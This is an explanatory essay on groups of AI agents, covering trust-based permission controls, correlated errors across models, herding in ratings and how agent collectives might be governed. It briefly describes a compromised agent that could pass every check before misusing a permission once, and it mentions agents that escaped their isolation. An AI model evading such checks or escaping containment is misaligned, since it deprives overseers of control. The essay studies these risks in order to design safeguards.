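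The evidence that trust raises task success is much weaker than the evidence that it raises exposure. Xu and colleagues write that task success rose with trust, but the success rates they give for Llama, 5, 22 and 71 per cent, are identical to its exposure rates, and the graph they cite plots exposure. These results therefore do not show that an agent which trusts nobody gets less done, though that is plausible.

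Two defences reduced the exposure. Splitting confidential information among several agents lowered Llama's exposure rate at high trust from 71 to 38 per cent, and adding a guardian agent to check messages lowered it to 36 per cent. But at low trust, splitting the information raised the rate from 5 to 15 per cent, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages it required. Because a guardian can block other agents' messages, it also reintroduces some central control.

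### Testing a proposed solution

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes to resolve the conflict by giving agents temporary permissions that depend on several kinds of trust. The system scores each agent on accuracy, behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. A low score for accuracy also reduces the other four, so an agent cannot keep its permissions just by being agreeable. The system recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws a permission when the combined score is too low.

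Each score is a beta-style estimate in which a failure counts three times as much as a success. If an agent passes 90 per cent of its checks, its score settles at

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75

Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent that was reliable for 80 steps, then began to fail 70 per cent of its accuracy checks while its behaviour remained agreeable. A system based only on behaviour would have let it keep its permissions. The proposed system withdrew them after 3.1 steps on average, once the combined score fell below 0.55.

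Under the same formulas, honest agents could lose their permissions too. Suppose an honest agent passes 90 per cent of the checks of every kind, so that each score is 0.75. If the other four scores depend fully on accuracy, each falls to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With equal weights, the combined score is then about 0.58, barely above the cut-off. Two failed accuracy checks in a row would lower it to 0.54, below the cut-off, and the agent would need five successes in a row to get its permission back. An agent that fails one check in ten has two failures in a row about once every 110 checks.

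Making the other scores less dependent on accuracy would give honest agents more room for error, but the system would take longer to catch a compromised one. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often their system wrongly withdraws permissions. They also did not measure task success, so we cannot tell from the simulation whether the system preserves the benefits of trust.

The simulated attacker was also easy to detect, because it failed most of its accuracy checks as soon as it turned malicious. A more careful attacker could pass every check until it received a valuable permission and then misuse it once. Withdrawing the permission afterwards would not help if the damage was permanent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. These limits protect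 the owner even when it has misjudged an agent.

Permissions that depend on trust also need a controller that receives the results of the checks and manages the agents' access to their tools. A company can run one for its own systems. In an open system, each owner can control access only to its own data and tools, so an agent that loses its permissions from one owner may keep those granted by others.

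## Do trustworthy agents make a trustworthy group?

A group of agents can fail even if every defence against cheating works, each agent's score matches its real behaviour, and owners deal only with agents that score well. Each score describes one agent, and many failures are not the fault of any single agent. For example, no car in the Waymo lot deserved a lower score after a noisy night.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that aligned agents, meaning agents that act in line with human values, do not necessarily form an aligned collective. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back at the next warning. A reputation system could identify those ten boats, but there is no offender to identify when every agent does its job well and the trouble comes from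 how similar the agents are, or from the ratings themselves.

### Five opinions or one?

A common safeguard is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

If the five are copies that always err together, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, no better than one agent. Testing the agents individually cannot distinguish these two groups, because every agent scores 90 per cent in both.

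Real groups fall somewhere in between. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

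The panel of nine judges reached 72 per cent accuracy by majority vote, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. An "error" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and those people were divided on many items, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

The table compares majority votes with the best single model on Kohli's three collections and on a legal test from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

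| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison favours the best model, since nobody knows which one it is until the answers are marked. But in the legal test, the vote discarded many correct answers. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, while the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

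Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency towards shared errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing more accurate agents for a group may therefore make their errors less independent.

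Correlations between pairs of agents can also understate how often all the agents fail at once. Suppose three agents are each wrong half of the time. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. But if the number of wrong agents is always odd, any two are still independent, and all three are wrong one time in four. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, when the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Choosing among the models' answers could not have solved those problems, whatever the method. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared error.

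Mixing models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it may not help much. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong together 4.2 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent, while lowering each model's error rate to 7 per cent instead reduces it to 2.8 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured shared error among 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using two methods of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By the other method,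 that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Using different models removes some shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model had to interpret the same teammate, and all three were wrong at the same time 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed the part of this excess that was specific to one model, but not the part that arose because some cases were hard for every model.

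Models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored similarity on a scale where answers to unrelated requests get between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, the similarity between a single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

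Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this scale makes the models look more alike than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study compared the models with people.

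A shared view of the market can harm a group of trading agents. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models agreed on trading signals even without communicating.

Shared judgements can also harm outsiders. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers with the same job to fill, each using a randomly chosen model to rank real CVs and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of this difference is reasonable, because employers who judge well will agree about who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom all the models misjudge has no other employer to turn to, and no single employer could detect this from its own records.

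### When accurate ratings cause crowding

Reputation can itself produce emergent behaviour. Suppose 100 customers each send one parcel a day with whichever of two couriers has the higher rating that morning. Each courier can deliver at most 60 parcels a day on time. Each night, the rating site averages a courier's old rating with its on-time rate for the day to get its new rating. A courier with no parcels keeps its old rating.

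| Day | A's rating | B's rating | Everyone chooses | Late parcels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.940 | A | 40 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.940 | B | 40 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.770 | A | 40 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.770 | B | 40 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.685 | A | 40 |

An even split would deliver every parcel on time. Both couriers are honest and equally good, and the ratings correctly record what happened, yet 40 parcels are late every day and both ratings sink towards 0.6. As with the two servers, everyone reacts to the same outdated information. The swings would stop if customers chose at random, with chances in proportion to the ratings, because about 50 would then go to each courier. But some customers would still pick a bad courier if one were listed.

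Ratings can also stay wrong. Suppose two new couriers with capacity to spare both deliver 80 per cent of parcels on time, and customers use the beta estimate. If one delivers its first parcel on time and the other delivers late, they score 0.67 and 0.33. Customers who always pick the higher score will almost never try the unlucky courier again, so its score stays too low. The chance of such an unequal start is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent.

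In this example each customer at least judges its own delivery independently, but people who can see earlier ratings may be influenced by them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that this influence is hard to establish by observation, since an item with high ratings may get more simply because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, therefore ran a randomised experiment on a Reddit-like news site.

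The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave each comment an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote as soon as it was posted. According to Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments got the up-vote and 1,942 the down-vote. The up-vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. A down-vote attracted further down-votes, but other people corrected it with enough up-votes to cancel the effect. MIT News reports that herding appeared in politics, culture and business, but not in economics, IT or general news.

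The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes may depend on the site. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. A random up-vote raised posts' final scores by 11 per cent but had no such effect on comments. A random down-vote reduced scores by 5 per cent for posts and 37 per cent for comments. Reddit uses scores to decide what people see first, whereas the other site ordered comments only by time, so a vote on Reddit changes an item's visibility as well as its apparent quality.

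In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several copies of the same market to find out how differently the whole ranking might have turned out, which a single item's score does not show. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier members of that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

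In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads. Because the songs were identical in every world, information about them could not have predicted the winners exactly.

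All of these experiments involved people. Language-model agents followed the majority in De Marzo and colleagues' tests, so they may herd on ratings too, but those tests used arbitrary letters rather than ratings.

### Ratings that stop working

A reputation system can also fail as a whole when conditions change slightly. Manoel and Vicente (2012) studied this in *Statistical mechanics of reputation systems in autonomous networks*, using methods from the physics of magnets. In their model, each member of a network is either reliable and rates its neighbours correctly, or unreliable and reverses every rating. Each rating then stays unchanged with probability p, and otherwise noise flips it. The belief propagation algorithm estimates who is reliable by repeatedly passing estimates between neighbours and using the ratings to revise them.

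When half of the members are reliable and each has three neighbours, there is a threshold at p ≈ 0.853. In a very large network below the threshold, the ratings do no better than a coin toss. Above it, they begin to separate the two types. The threshold comes from two competing effects. Each step through the network weakens the evidence by a factor of (2p − 1)², while the number of paths that carry evidence grows by a factor of one less than the number of neighbours, c. The two balance when

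(c − 1) × (2p − 1)² = 1

When each member has ten neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.67, so more ratings can make up for noisier ones. Even above the threshold, nobody can tell from the ratings alone which half is reliable, because swapping everyone's type would leave every rating unchanged. Someone has to know the type of at least a few members to tell the halves apart, much as EigenTrust needs its pre-trusted agents.

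There is no such threshold if most members are reliable and the algorithm is given correct figures for the noise and the share of reliable members. But if the algorithm greatly overestimates the accuracy of the ratings, or if enough members rate at random, many conflicting sets of reputations can fit the ratings almost equally well, and the algorithm may fail to find the best one. With 60 per cent of members reliable, even a small error in the noise figure hurt performance when p was near 0.85.

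Simpler methods can be worse than having no ratings. If 70 per cent of members are reliable, p is 0.7 and everyone has three neighbours, judging members by the majority of the ratings they receive is wrong 38 per cent of the time, while trusting everybody is wrong only 30 per cent of the time. These figures describe random networks with one simple kind of liar, so the exact thresholds will not apply to a real marketplace.

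### Terms that nobody wrote

When a group of well-behaved agents does harm, it is also unclear who should answer for it. Baronchelli draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who distinguished the "actor" who makes an agreement from the "author" on whose authority the actor makes it. An owner who authorises an agent to buy and sell is the author of the agent's bargains and is bound by them. But thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms, which limit what everyone can agree to even though nobody authorised them.

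An agent's owner may not notice a bad outcome. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which AI agents traded goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly given a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model did worse, but they could not see the deals they might have got otherwise, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as the others did.

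One way to assign responsibility for what a group does is to treat the group itself as an agent. In *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss this with the philosopher, who helped develop the idea that companies and states are goal-directed agents. The idea fits some groups of AI agents better than others. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the OpenAI agents in July had developed shared norms and institutions. A set of rival pricing programs, by contrast, has no common goal or decision procedure, and unlike a company it has no assets from which to pay damages.

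Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. The equivalent here would be one platform that registers every agent, monitors every deal and can stop any of them. It could limit each owner to one identity and monitor the group as a whole, and anyone harmed would know where to complain. But nobody could overrule the platform when it made a mistake, and its owner could write rules that favoured its own agents. Sole ownership doesn't guarantee control either, since OpenAI ran all the agents that escaped their isolation in July.

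The case for leaving the rules to markets is that nobody knows the best rules in advance. If platforms compete, owners can move their agents away from bad terms, and a mistaken rule harms only those who stay. This argument is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. The people living beside the parking lot, for example, couldn't stop the honking by switching robotaxi companies. Switching also doesn't help when the market itself produces the bad terms, as when every seller's program has learned to keep prices high.

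Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms, rather than a sovereign or an open market. He proposes that different institutions hold different powers, as they do in financial markets. In the Flash Crash, for example, an exchange's safeguard paused trading, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and the staffs of two regulators worked out what had happened. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

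Others have reached similar conclusions. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) presents a proposal by Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça for "polycentric" governance, with several centres of authority. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a large agent economy, closely connected to the human one, is on course to emerge by accident, and suggests designing its markets deliberately. The case for divided powers still rests on analogy, because no such arrangement for AI agents has a track record. Financial regulators also had decades to build their arrangements, and they can require firms to hand over trading records.

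### Measuring the group itself

Any of these institutions would need evidence about the group. The simplest kind is a total, such as the number of cars honking or parcels arriving late. Totals can reveal interaction that tests of individual agents miss. For 10,000 cars that honk independently, each in one hour out of ten, the standard deviation of the hourly total was 30. If any two cars have a correlation of ρ, it is

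30 × √(1 + 9,999 × ρ)

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in a test of two cars, but it raises the standard deviation of the total to about 300. Someone counting honks could detect the increase without knowing anything about the software. The count would not show whether the cars were reacting to each other or to a common cause, such as the evening rush.

Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims separately, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. Up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses models that consistently accept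 the false claim and reject the true one.

Open systems are hard to monitor mainly because each owner holds only part of the data. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* calls for platforms to run permanent swarm-detection dashboards and for a UN-backed observatory to track influence campaigns. Both are still proposals, and there are no results yet on how many swarms they would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

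Testing whole populations before release can find problems that monitoring would find only after the harm. The group-size experiments with the naming game showed that such tests must cover large groups as well as small ones. The music market experiment suggests that testers also need to run the same population several times from the same start. Its eight worlds were enough to show that a song's success was unpredictable, but detecting a rare collapse would take far more runs. Tests also cover only the mixture of agents that testers chose, and in an open system that mixture changes whenever an owner adds an agent or updates a model.

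Limits on speed and connection require less prediction. The best evidence for speed limits is the five-second pause that preceded the recovery in the Flash Crash, but this is a single case, and we can't know whether the market would have recovered without the pause. A pause long enough for share trading may also be far too short for agents whose mistakes take people hours to discover.

There is also a good reason to limit connections. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that when agents interact with each other and with many digital services, the resulting dependencies make cascading failures harder to predict. But the experiments don't establish a general rule for how many connections are safe. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, a sparser network made the favoured convention easier to overturn for one model and harder for another.
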